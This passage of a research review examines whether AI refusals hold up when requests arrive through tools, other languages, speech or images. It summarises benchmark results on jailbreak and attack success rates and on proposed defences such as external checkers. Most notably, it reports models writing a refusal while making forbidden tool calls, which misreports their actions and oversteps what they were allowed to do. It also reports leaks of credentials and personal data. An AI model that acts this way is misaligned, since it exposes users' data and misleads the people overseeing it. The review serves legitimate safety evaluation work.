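- The model made no forbidden call.
- It made a forbidden call, but its final text refused and contained no personal data. Cartagena and Teixeira call this a "GAP".
- It made a forbidden call and repeated personal data in its text, which they call a "LEAK".
- It made a forbidden call, with neither a refusal nor personal data in the text.

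The table gives the first two outcomes as shares of all harmful interactions, under the neutral, safety and tool-encouraging prompts in that order.

| Model | No forbidden call | Refusal in text with a forbidden call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% / 95% / 74% | 2% / 1% / 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% / 73% / 16% | 21% / 7% / 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% / 57% / 24% | 4% / 5% / 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% / 38% / 50% | 4% / 7% / 1% |
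| Kimi K2.5 | 30% / 64% / 25% | 8% / 6% / 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% / 60% / 15% | 7% / 4% / 8% |

Most figures in the last column are small because the models often didn't refuse in words at all, and without a refusal there is nothing for the call to contradict. A developer who wants to know whether to trust a refusal needs to divide by the number of refusals instead. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in text 266 times, and 211 of those refusals came with a forbidden call:

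$$P(\text{forbidden call} \mid \text{refusal in text}) = \frac{211}{266} \approx 79.3\%$$

The same 211 cases make up 28% of GPT-5.2's roughly 756 interactions under that prompt. Claude's conditional rate was 7.2%, and the other four models' rates ranged from 34.3% to 53.2%.

The safety prompt reduced forbidden calls in all six models, and the conditional rates fell to between 1.0% for Claude and 31.3% for DeepSeek. Even with this prompt, there were 219 cases in which a model refused in words after making a forbidden call. That a few sentences of instruction changed behaviour so much suggests the models had some relevant understanding that they didn't use under the neutral prompt.

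Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text only after the last tool call, so a model counted in the 79.3% figure might have queried a database, seen that the results were confidential and then declined to pass them on. They count the call as a violation because a real query would already have run. That's reasonable for measuring harm, but the figure doesn't show a model refusing and acting at the same moment.

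Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, provide evidence that models sometimes refuse a harmful request in text while making a tool call for it. They gave seven small open models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page and a tool to fetch it. When a model called the tool on a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn 33.6% of the time, before it could have read the page. A change of mind after reading the page therefore can't explain the whole mismatch between text and tool calls.

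Claude's lead in the table is harder to interpret. It made no tool calls in 74% of interactions under the neutral prompt, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among interactions with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude mainly avoids tools. But avoiding tools may be how Claude refuses, in which case excluding those interactions removes its successes. Its rate of tool use on the legitimate requests would help decide between these readings.

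### The same requests with and without tools

Every interaction in *Mind the GAP* included tools, so it can't show whether a model would have refused the same request in an ordinary chat. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) added that comparison in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each matched group of three contained a plain chat request, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure to comply. They used fixed rules to check for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or filling in a false authorisation.

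Their main measure counts only requests that the model refused in chat:

$$\Delta = \frac{N_{\text{refused in chat, unsafe call with tools}}}{N_{\text{refused in chat}}}$$

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools available, it made unsafe calls on about 150 of those 289, or 51.9%. The last column of the table, calculated from the published rates, shows how often the models made unsafe calls on requests they had *not* refused in chat.

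| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after chat refusal | The same, under pressure | Unsafe call without chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% | 48% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% | 24% |

The gap reached 66% for Qwen under pressure, but most of it was already there without pressure. Refusals did carry over in part. In every model, requests refused in chat led to unsafe calls less often than other requests did (last column), and in Llama less than half as often. Comparing models is less informative, because a model that rarely uses tools makes few unsafe calls. Command R, for example, called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe.

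Gupta and colleagues also changed the wording of the prompts along with the availability of tools. They never mentioned tools in the chat prompts but asked for particular ones in the other versions, so some of the gap could come from the wording.

They then used the refusal direction to look for a cause inside the models. In four of the five models, all except Llama, activity along this direction was lower with tools than in chat. In all five, lower activity predicted unsafe calls. When one unsafe and one safe case were compared at random, the unsafe one had lower activity between 76% and 86% of the time.

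To test whether the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls, Gupta and colleagues reset it to its level in the matching chat prompt. This reversed 24% of unsafe calls in Qwen, 20% in Mistral, 34% in Command R and 13% in Llama. In Gemma it reversed 90%, almost always because the model stopped calling tools. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% remained unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model calls a tool more than whether the call is safe.

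These results don't rule out a larger role for the models' internal recognition of harm. The researchers restored only one direction at one layer, and that direction controlled refusal imperfectly. Removing it from Qwen raised the refusal rate for harmful chat requests from 78% to 94%, instead of lowering it. Llama's result also needs caution, because its rate of unsafe calls was 61% in this experiment and 29% in the main one.

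### Recognising harm without refusing

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, found that models' internal signs that a request is harmful mostly persist when tools are introduced, which suggests that the models still understand the harm. They tested eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on matched requests and introduced the tool setting in steps. The table shows refusal rates for three of the models.

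| Model | Chat | Told it is an agent, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Telling a model that it was an agent had little effect on how often it refused, but showing it the tools lowered refusal rates in all eight models, even when the instructions asked for an answer in prose. The three models in the table refused at almost the same rate in chat, but at rates ranging from about 10% to 78% when instructed to act.

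Rodríguez and colleagues next computed a direction in the models' internal activations that separated harmful from harmless requests in chat, and applied it to the same models with tools. It scored a harmful request above a harmless one between 76% and 91% of the time (chance would be 50%). But the models often complied with tools at harm scores where they refused in chat, so in effect they needed a higher score to refuse. This difference was greatest for requests that scored as only mildly harmful.

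This doesn't fit either of the original explanations well. The models recognised harm in both settings, as the understanding explanation predicts, but they didn't reliably refuse when they recognised it. The case for reasoning used two probabilities: $j$, that a model judges a request correctly, and $f$, that it acts on the judgement. Tools seem to reduce $f$ more than $j$. However, Rodríguez and colleagues used a language model to score chat but scored tool use by checking for particular calls, so part of the difference in refusal rates may come from the scoring.

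Adding tools also changes two things at once, because it makes harmful actions possible and puts a block of structured data in the prompt. To separate these changes, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, described the same tools in JSON and in plain text. They also tested a version that kept the JSON structure but replaced the meaningful words with invented ones. For each version, the table gives the probability that a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one along the refusal direction from ordinary chat.

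| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, no tools | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Tools described in JSON | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same tools in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| JSON structure with invented words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Describing the tools in plain text restored about half to three-quarters of the lost separation, while removing the tools' meaning restored little or none. Making the chat prompt equally long had little effect. The notation therefore caused most of the loss, perhaps because models learn to associate it with taking action during tool-use training. The conversion to plain text also dropped some details, such as which values were required, so the two descriptions weren't perfectly equivalent.

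This is the clearest evidence so far that a structured format can weaken refusal when the meaning barely changes. But only the tool descriptions were in JSON and the requests were in prose, so this wasn't a test of harmful content in tables.

Nawal and colleagues found some evidence that models respond to the meaning of a request. They split 147 harmful requests into a topic, an action and a level of detail, then removed each part or replaced it with something neutral. Changing the action altered the rate of tool calls by 19 points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail. When the user had a protective or educational purpose, six of the seven models fetched pages on the same harmful topics at least 99.7% of the time, so these models can't have been reacting to topic keywords alone. But replacing an action also replaces its words, so the experiment doesn't fully separate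 meaning from vocabulary.

### What follows for the five remedies

*AgentAlign* (2025) directly supports adding tool calls to the safety data. Its safety training on agent tasks raised refusal rates by up to 60 to 70 points for harms such as harassment and hate speech. Training on text alone can sometimes reduce harmful tool calls too. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless ones with answers, none involving tools. Harmful calls fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 points in the three models that kept at least 94.9% of their harmless calls. The other four used tools less on harmless requests, stopped using them or produced garbled calls. The researchers trained each model only once, so these results are early, but they suggest that safety data for agents should include harmless tool calls for the same reason that the multiple-choice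 pilot needed harmless questions.

Consistency training could use chat refusals as targets, since the models refused far more often in chat. The target would have to cover the whole turn, including the absence of a tool call. Harmless requests need a different target, because a chat reply contains no tool call and copying it would teach the model to stop using tools. For these requests, a developer could record the model's ordinary behaviour with tools and use that as the target.

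The evidence is mixed for methods that change the internal representations that formats share. Models still carry a signal of harm in tool settings, which these methods could use, but strengthening a single refusal direction blocks too many harmless calls. When Gupta and colleagues tested this on Mistral and Llama, the strength that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of harmless ones. The difference that Pan and colleagues measured between JSON and plain text might be a better target, since moving a model's activations against it led to fewer harmful calls and more refusals. Removing dangerous knowledge would do little here, because a harmful call such as exporting private records doesn't require any.

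The difficulty with reasoning as a remedy is getting the model to act on its conclusions. Cartagena and Teixeira examined 254 cases in which Claude made forbidden calls, and in 222 of them Claude had recognised the problem in its reasoning before going ahead. In one case, it reasoned that the tools had their own access controls. The count is approximate because the cases were sorted by keyword search, but the result suggests that safety rules need to say explicitly that a model may not leave the decision to the next system. The experiments on models' internal signals don't test reasoning fairly, because Rodríguez and colleagues switched off extended reasoning where they could and Gupta and colleagues ran their tests without it.

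These findings most strongly support using a separate checker that reads tool calls and their contents before they run. Checking only the text reply isn't enough, because GPT-5.2 sometimes redacted personal data there while passing the real values to a tool. When Cartagena and Teixeira blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the results, leaks under the neutral prompt fell by 6 to 31 points, although the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before.

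Pan and colleagues used their finding to build a checker called SafeKeep. The model first judges each request with the tools described in plain text, and only requests that pass go to the normal system, which describes the tools in JSON. Across four models, the average refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 23.8% to 70.6%, though the models still failed to refuse nearly three in ten. A similar check that kept the JSON did worse, so the conversion to plain text itself helped, as it did in the Structure Rewriting Guardrail.

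### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive test would vary meaning, wording and format independently. Researchers could write harmful and harmless requests in pairs, each in one version with alarming words and one without, and present every version as prose, a table, JSON and code. The model would always answer in prose, with no tools, so that only the input changed. For each structured format, they could then estimate

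$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_H H + \beta_W W + F\,(\gamma_0 + \gamma_H H + \gamma_W W)$$

where $p$ is the probability of refusal, $H$ is 1 for a harmful request, $W$ is 1 for alarming words and $F$ is 1 for the structured format. If refusals follow meaning, $\beta_H$ should be large and $\gamma_H$ close to zero. If they follow familiar wording, $\beta_W$ should be large, $\beta_H$ small and $\gamma_W$ negative, because the words no longer appear in familiar sentences.

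The analysis should include only requests that the model understood, which researchers can check by asking a separate harmless question, as Omni-SafetyBench does. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 90% to 80%, researchers would need about 200 harmful requests in each format, or fewer if they compared matched pairs.

Researchers could repeat the test with tools available, describing them once in JSON and once in plain text, to see whether the format or the ability to act weakens refusals more. If a model kept refusing harmful requests in tables and code but refused less often when it had tools, the main problem would be that it recognizes harmful requests but fails to act on that recognition.

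Olmo 3 would be a good model for a further experiment because its developers publish their safety data. Researchers could train one copy on the safety examples in prose and another on the same examples with half converted to tables, then test both on harmful requests in tables, JSON and code. If refusals already depend on a request's meaning rather than its format, the two copies should perform about equally. If the second copy does better only on tables, it has learned to refuse harmful requests in that format without generalizing to the others.

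## Whether refusals carry over to other languages, speech and images

Researchers have run far more matched tests across languages, speech and images than across tables and code. The gap in refusal rates between forms varies too much from model to model for a single figure to describe it. Some models refuse about equally often in every form, and a few are least safe in typed English. Others give harmful answers several times as often when a prompt includes a picture or recording. All of these tests predate the models released in autumn 2026.

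### Languages

The older view is that models are less safe in "low-resource" languages, which have little text available for training. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), an early source of this view, classed Bengali, Javanese and Swahili as low-resource. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) reported the same tendency across the 24 official languages of the European Union, and found no sign that models refused harmless requests more often in the less common ones.

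Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested that view on a much larger scale. They gave 315 harmful requests in ten languages to 16 commercial models from five companies. Most models ran at several randomness settings, giving 61 configurations in total. Each configuration received every request ten times in each language, and GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million responses.

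An attack success rate can't show whether a failure comes from the model, the request or the language. Zhang and colleagues separated these with a method from educational testing, where statisticians estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

- $\theta_j$ is the general robustness of model $j$, and $\delta_{jL}$ is how much safer or less safe that model is in language $L$ than in English.
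- $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of request $i$ in English, $\gamma_L$ is the extra difficulty of language $L$, and $\tau_{iL}$ is the extra difficulty of that one request in that language.
- $\alpha_i$ is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability.

Suppose $\theta$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 2, and $\beta$ and $\delta$ are zero. In English, the model responds safely with probability $\sigma(2)$, or 88%. In a language with $\gamma = 0.3$, the probability for a request with $\tau = 0.5$ falls to $\sigma(0.4)$, or 60%. Most of the drop comes from the effect of this particular request in this language, so retraining the model on the language in general might not fix it.

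It is impossible to tell from the data alone whether a language is hard or many requests just happen to be hard in it. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages, held their $\tau$ close to zero, and assumed that most other gaps were small. When they left a language out of the fitting, the model still scored a safe response above an unsafe one 87.5% of the time.

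English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Grok models gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models more often followed the older pattern, with their highest rates of unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese.

The count of 22 overstates the evidence somewhat, because configurations of the same model behave alike. If each model is counted once, English was the least safe language for six of 16. On a second set of requests, English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. But eight of these were GPT configurations, and only half of the Grok configurations that had shown the reversal on the first set showed it again. The reversal therefore appears on more than one benchmark, though which models show it depends partly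 on the requests.

Poor comprehension explains little of the gap between English and the low-resource languages. Only 2.2% of Grok's responses showed a failure to understand, and correcting for these still left its unsafe rate six to nine points higher in English than in any low-resource language. Comprehension can matter more in other cases. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports fewer harmful answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu, but also more irrelevant and garbled ones.

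Models were still less consistent in low-resource languages, so a single test in them is less informative. More individual requests were also unusually hard in these languages. Outside the 40 reference requests, the share of requests with a gap larger than the language's general effect was 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in these gaps, although some of the largest came from translation errors, such as "hot-wire a car" becoming "warm a car". Native speakers examined 30 well-translated requests with extreme gaps, and in 12 they found a concept foreign to the culture or a change in how threatening the request sounded. The sample is small, but it suggests that a literal translation isn't always an equivalent input.

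The older view therefore holds for some model families but not all. Consistency training usually treats the plain English response as the target, which would make a model like Grok less safe in Bengali.

### Testing one wording

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (August 2026) shows why average rates can hide differences between languages. It tested each request in five forms: plain English, an English paraphrase, Chinese, a mix of English and Chinese, and an indirect English question. The table gives the share of 370 harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

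| Model | Plain English | Chinese | At least one of five forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 6.2% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 7.8% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro looks safer in Chinese than in English, but it may still need work in Chinese, because the requests that failed in one form were often not the ones that failed in another. Testing in a single form found on average 53% of the failures found by testing in all five, and testing in three forms found 85%.

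Refusal rates can also be a misleading measure of safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 58.6% of the Chinese requests, compared with 71.4% of the English ones, yet gave fewer unsafe answers in Chinese because it more often answered without giving usable harmful detail.

These percentages cover only the five forms tested, three of which came from the same Chinese translation software. The indirect questions kept the original intent only 82.4% of the time, but leaving out every form that had lost its intent barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's result, which fell from 27.8% to 25.9%.

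### Harmful words spoken aloud

Speech can carry a harmful request in its words, or it can add information that a transcript would leave out. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested these two cases separately, in both English and Chinese, on six speech models. They also ran two of the models in a reasoning mode.

Refusals carried over well to speech when the harm was in the words. Without jailbreak wording, all the open models and GPT-4o Audio refused more than 91% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of typed English requests and 92.1% of clear recordings. Jailbreaks that built up over several turns weakened refusals in both text and speech, but more so in text.

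Secrets were an exception for the two Gemini models. When users asked Gemini 3 Pro to repeat, format or save credentials such as account numbers, it disclosed them in 23.9% of typed requests and 77.7% of spoken ones. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 68.5% and 89.8%. The open models disclosed credentials at high rates in both text and speech, but slightly less often in speech, so speech doesn't generally make models more likely to disclose them. Gemini 3 Pro had learned a safeguard for typed requests that didn't extend to spoken ones.

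Two other studies found larger gaps for harmful requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, used speech software to read 520 harmful requests in a neutral voice and in five emotions at three intensities each, making 8,320 recordings. Averaged over the emotions, six of ten models gave unsafe answers more often to speech than to text, and four less often. SALMONN 13B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 48.5% for text to 73.6% for speech, while Qwen2.5-Omni's fell from 1.0% to 0.2%.

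The emotion that led to the most unsafe answers differed between models. There is only weak support for Feng and colleagues' conclusion that moderate emotion often poses the greatest risk. They compared intensities only for each model's most dangerous emotion, and the moderate version was worst in five of the ten models. Several of the differences between intensities were about one percentage point, or five requests. The clearest effect of intensity was in the opposite direction, with MiniCPM-o 2.6 giving unsafe answers to 16.9% of very angry requests and 3.7% of moderately angry ones.

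Their results also depend heavily on the choice of measure. For SALMONN 7B, the share of responses without a refusal phrase rose from 19.8% for text to 87.0% for speech, but the share with harmful content rose only from 23.7% to 28.1%. Most of the increase in responses without a refusal phrase therefore came from responses that had no harmful content either, perhaps because the model had misunderstood the request.

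Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, built a benchmark called RedVox from human recordings because synthetic voices may not represent real users. Volunteers recorded harmful requests and stereotypes in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and 26 of them agreed to have their recordings released. Eight models gave unsafe responses 5.1% of the time in English and 10.0% in the other languages. All five languages have plenty of training data, so a shortage of data alone doesn't explain the gap. Most of the gap came from open models, which may have had less safety training outside English than commercial ones.

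Rates ranged from 1.1% for GPT-realtime-2 to 21.9% for Voxtral. GPT-realtime-2's rate was low partly because it misunderstood some requests, which was the only reason another 9.9% of its responses were harmless. In most of the open models, harmful and borderline responses became more common when a typed request came with silence or background noise, and still more common when the harmful part was spoken. Adding sound that contained no request raised Voxtral's rate by up to 20 percentage points. The wording of the requests hadn't changed, so the audio itself must have weakened the model's safeguards.

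The three studies' results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies tested different models and requests. Much of the gap in the emotion study came from older models that were already unsafe in text. RedVox includes stereotypes, to which models often gave borderline responses, whereas the main refusal test in VoxSafeBench used plainly harmful requests. RedVox's spoken requests also put the harmful statement in a recording and a follow-up question in text, so the model had to combine the two. The newer Qwen3-Omni did well in both recent studies, refusing more than 91% of requests in one and responding unsafely to 3.4% in the other.

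### Harm in the voice or the background

Wang and colleagues also wrote requests that are harmless in themselves but call for a different response because of who is speaking or what can be heard in the background. In one example, a child asks how to use a power drill, and the model should notice the child's voice and suggest finding an adult. Each prompt included a reminder that voices and background sounds might matter, so models may do worse in ordinary use.

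The researchers counted a response as aware if it mentioned the cue and then warned the user or declined. They also asked each model directly about the same recording, for example whether the speaker was a child or an adult.

| Model | Child's voice: recognised | Child's voice: acted on | Slurred speech: recognised | Slurred speech: acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.1% | 39.5% | 92.5% | 76.1% |
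| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.4% | 49.3% | 90.0% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 57.5% | 0.0% | 92.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 90.0% | 0.5% | 61.2% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning | 92.0% | 18.5% | 81.6% | 25.9% |
| Kimi-Audio | 1.3% | 0.3% | 72.4% | 1.4% |

Kimi-Audio could hardly distinguish a child's voice from an adult's. Most of the other models could, but they still answered as usual. The scoring gives no credit for a cautious answer that doesn't mention the child, but that isn't the main reason for the low scores. Gemini 3 Pro gave a direct answer 59.5% of the time, and GPT-4o Audio always did.

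To find the cause, Wang and colleagues added the cue to the request in words, such as "The speaker is a child". If $A$ is a model's score with the cue only in the audio, $T$ its score with the cue in words, and $R$ the best score among three strong text models, then

$$R - A = (T - A) + (R - T)$$

The first part of the sum is the loss from having to hear the cue, and the second is the loss that remains when the model can read it. For a child's voice, Gemini 3 Pro's shortfall was 53 points, of which 45.5 disappeared when the cue was written out. For an angry speaker asking about a dangerous tool, the shortfall was 72.5 points, and only 15.7 disappeared. With the written cue, the model mostly responded appropriately to a child but still often failed to calm an angry user first.

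People may disagree about some of these expectations, such as whether a child asking about a light bulb needs an adult. Models also varied by situation. When bystanders could overhear a sensitive conversation, Gemini 3 Pro took account of them 94.3% of the time, while GPT-4o Audio did so 8.3% of the time. The synthetic voices don't seem to explain the failures, because replacing them with human recordings for four kinds of cue changed average scores by at most 3.2 points.

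### Images, sound and text together

Omni-SafetyBench, the source of the comprehension-adjusted rates described earlier, covers the widest range of input combinations. Pan and colleagues converted each of 972 harmful requests into 24 versions, for a total of 23,328 tests, and evaluated 11 models. Some versions use a single modality, some pair text with an image, video or audio, and some combine text, audio and either an image or a video.

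From the conditional attack success rate (C-ASR) and conditional refusal rate (C-RR), they compute a safety score for each version:

$$s = \frac{(1 - \text{C-ASR})(1 + 0.5\,\text{C-RR})}{1.5}$$

A model that understands 100 inputs, answers 20 harmfully and refuses 60 scores $0.8 \times 1.3 / 1.5 \approx 0.69$. The score falls to 0.53 if it answers the same 20 harmfully and never refuses the rest. Cross-modal consistency depends on the standard deviation $\sigma_s$ of the 24 scores:

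$$\text{consistency} = e^{-5\sigma_s}$$

If three versions scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, $\sigma_s$ would be 0.16 and the consistency 0.44. Three scores of 0.3 would give a perfect consistency of 1, so consistency has the same limitation as link safety. The table gives conditional attack success rates by number of modalities, along with the published consistency scores.

| Model | One modality | Two | Three | Consistency |
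|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% | 0.62 |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% | 0.42 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% | 0.45 |
| Unified-IO 2 | 60.3% | 57.8% | 64.9% | 0.83 |

Unified-IO 2 has the highest consistency of all 11 models and is among the least safe. Gemini 3 Pro's consistency looks too high, because the published formula gives the model a safety score of about 0.64 with three modalities, but the paper reports 0.75. On the recalculated scores, its consistency would be at most 0.68. The discrepancy doesn't affect the attack success rates.

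For most models in the table, the larger increase came between one modality and two, although Pan and colleagues emphasise the danger of combining sound and vision, and seven of the 11 models had their worst result with three modalities. VITA-1.5 was much safer with one modality than with two, and adding a third made no difference. The correction for comprehension makes it unlikely that the models failed to read the inputs, so connecting a text instruction to harmful content in another modality seems to weaken refusal. That would also help explain the higher rates for the split requests in RedVox.

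### Harm that appears only in combination

Every version in Omni-SafetyBench began as a harmful text. In *MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026), the danger instead comes from combining an image, a sound and a typed remark, which may each seem harmless alone. The benchmark has 1,196 scenarios in matched pairs, one safe and one unsafe, that differ in only one or two details. Models had to identify which scenarios were safe.

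The best models, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were right about 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better on physical dangers than social ones. Gemini, for instance, recognised 80.6% of unsafe scenarios involving physical harm and 44.0% of those involving social harm.

To check whether the models had identified the deciding facts, Luong and colleagues calculated the share of those facts that appeared in each model's reasoning. Even Gemini averaged at most 0.455 in any category. The models tended to describe the scene, such as an office with a slamming door, but miss the detail that mattered, such as an interview ending abruptly. The shares are approximate because GPT-4o judged whether each fact appeared, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators.

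The researchers then gave three models the deciding facts in text. The table shows accuracy before and after. The results for safe scenarios and the averages were calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Unsafe scenarios | Safe scenarios | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% → 100% | 58% → 41% | 64% → 71% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 56% → 98% | 73% → 27% | 65% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 43% → 99% | 68% → 31% | 55% → 65% |

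The models caught nearly every danger but also called most safe scenes unsafe. In one case, they said a driver was using a phone because the phone had received a notification. Overall accuracy rose by only six to nine points in two models and fell slightly in the third, so better perception would not be enough. The models also have to weigh several facts together, whereas the cues in VoxSafeBench usually point to one response once a model notices them.

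### Which remedies fit each kind of harm

A typed request and a recording of it are equivalent inputs if the harm is in the words, but a recording of a child asking about a power drill carries different risks from its transcript. Link safety applies only to inputs that are equally harmful, so a model could satisfy it completely and still give the child an unsafe answer.

Any of the five remedies could help with converted requests, and not every combination seems to need its own data. Pan and colleagues compared several remedies on MiniCPM-o 2.6. The table gives conditional attack success rates after training on text-only safety data (HH-Harmless), after training on VLGuard's images and text, and with ECSO, which replaces images with descriptions.

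| Remedy | Text | Image and text | Speech and text | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% |
| Text-only training | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 40.1% |
| VLGuard training | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% |
| ECSO | 15.6% | 33.5% | 35.7% | 34.2% |

VLGuard contains no audio, but training on it cut the rate for speech by about two-thirds. Each dataset helped most with the modalities it contained, as Pan and colleagues stress, but the carry-over was also large. When they converted the training examples to match each test, the models did only slightly better than with the original data. This gain was smallest when all three modalities were combined, so converting data may not be enough for complex inputs.

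When the harm isn't in the words, removing dangerous knowledge wouldn't help, and some of the other remedies could make matters worse. Consistency training that used the transcript as the plain prompt would teach a model to give a child the ordinary instructions for the drill. Making speech resemble its transcript inside the model might also weaken the information about who is speaking. A checker that rewrites recordings as plain English would lose the cue unless it also described the voice and the background.

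The cue experiments suggest a better version of consistency training. A developer could write the cue into the text prompt, record the model's response, and train the model to respond the same way when the cue is only in the audio. For a child's voice, Gemini 3 Pro's target responses would then be appropriate 85% of the time instead of 39.5%. This wouldn't work for anger, because responses were usually poor even when the cue was written out. Developers would first have to decide how the model should respond to anger and teach it that rule.

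Reasoning has had mixed results. When a child was audible in the background, reasoning mode raised Qwen3-Omni's awareness from 0.5% to 49.3%, but the increase was only from 8.8% to 13.8% when users asked the model to amplify unsafe background audio. Reasoning did not improve Mimo-Audio's results on a child's voice. A separate checker could examine the voice and the scene if it received the original recording, though results from MCBench suggest that it might raise many false alarms.

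Wang and colleagues recommend new training data in which the right response depends on the speaker, the delivery or the scene. If such data included a request in a child's voice, it would also need the same words in an adult's voice with an ordinary answer, for the same reason that harmful multiple-choice questions need harmless ones beside them.

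## Whether the gap grows as models become more capable

Closing today's gaps might not be enough, because the next model will probably be able to read inputs that current models can't. If it also recognises harm in those inputs, its safety will keep up with its abilities; otherwise, developers will have to extend their safety training with every release.

### What scale might and might not fix

Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that larger models would not solve the problem by themselves. Competing objectives come from what developers train a model to do, which doesn't change with its size. Mismatched generalization could get worse, because a larger model can follow more kinds of input while its safety training covers the same ones unless someone extends it. For example, GPT-4 could follow a text encoding that GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not. GPT-4 struggled with a simple cipher, where 62%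 of its outcomes were unclear, but the researchers thought GPT-5 might manage it. New abilities also combine with old ones, so the number of inputs to cover can grow much faster than the number of abilities.

But some gaps in their data narrowed. With one role-play prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 97% of requests and GPT-4 to 50%. OpenAI had also put GPT-4 through extensive safety training, so size may not explain the drop.

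Even if the failure rate stays the same, each failure may do more harm as models become more capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that disguising a request made Claude Opus 4 less accurate. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five models and found that more capable models lost less accuracy on four of five benchmarks. A harmful answer from a stronger model is therefore more likely to be correct.

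The opposing view is that a model that understands a request better will also be better at recognising harm in it. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) reports that larger reasoning models were safer before the researchers added any defence, probably because they reasoned better. *CAVEAT* (2026) offers indirect support. It tested shopping agents in online stores that steer them towards worse purchases, and GPT-5.6 Sol made the best purchase 51.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. Resisting a sales tactic differs from refusing a harmful request, but both require a model to detect that something is wrong.

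Comparisons across many models show a weaker trend. *AgentPerturb* (2026) measured the share of their original score that agents lost when researchers disturbed their tasks. By this measure, a fall from 20 to 15 counts the same as a fall from 80 to 60, which matters because a weak model has fewer points to lose. On average, the three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which are one point apart on a capability index, had losses that differed more than tenfold on one benchmark.

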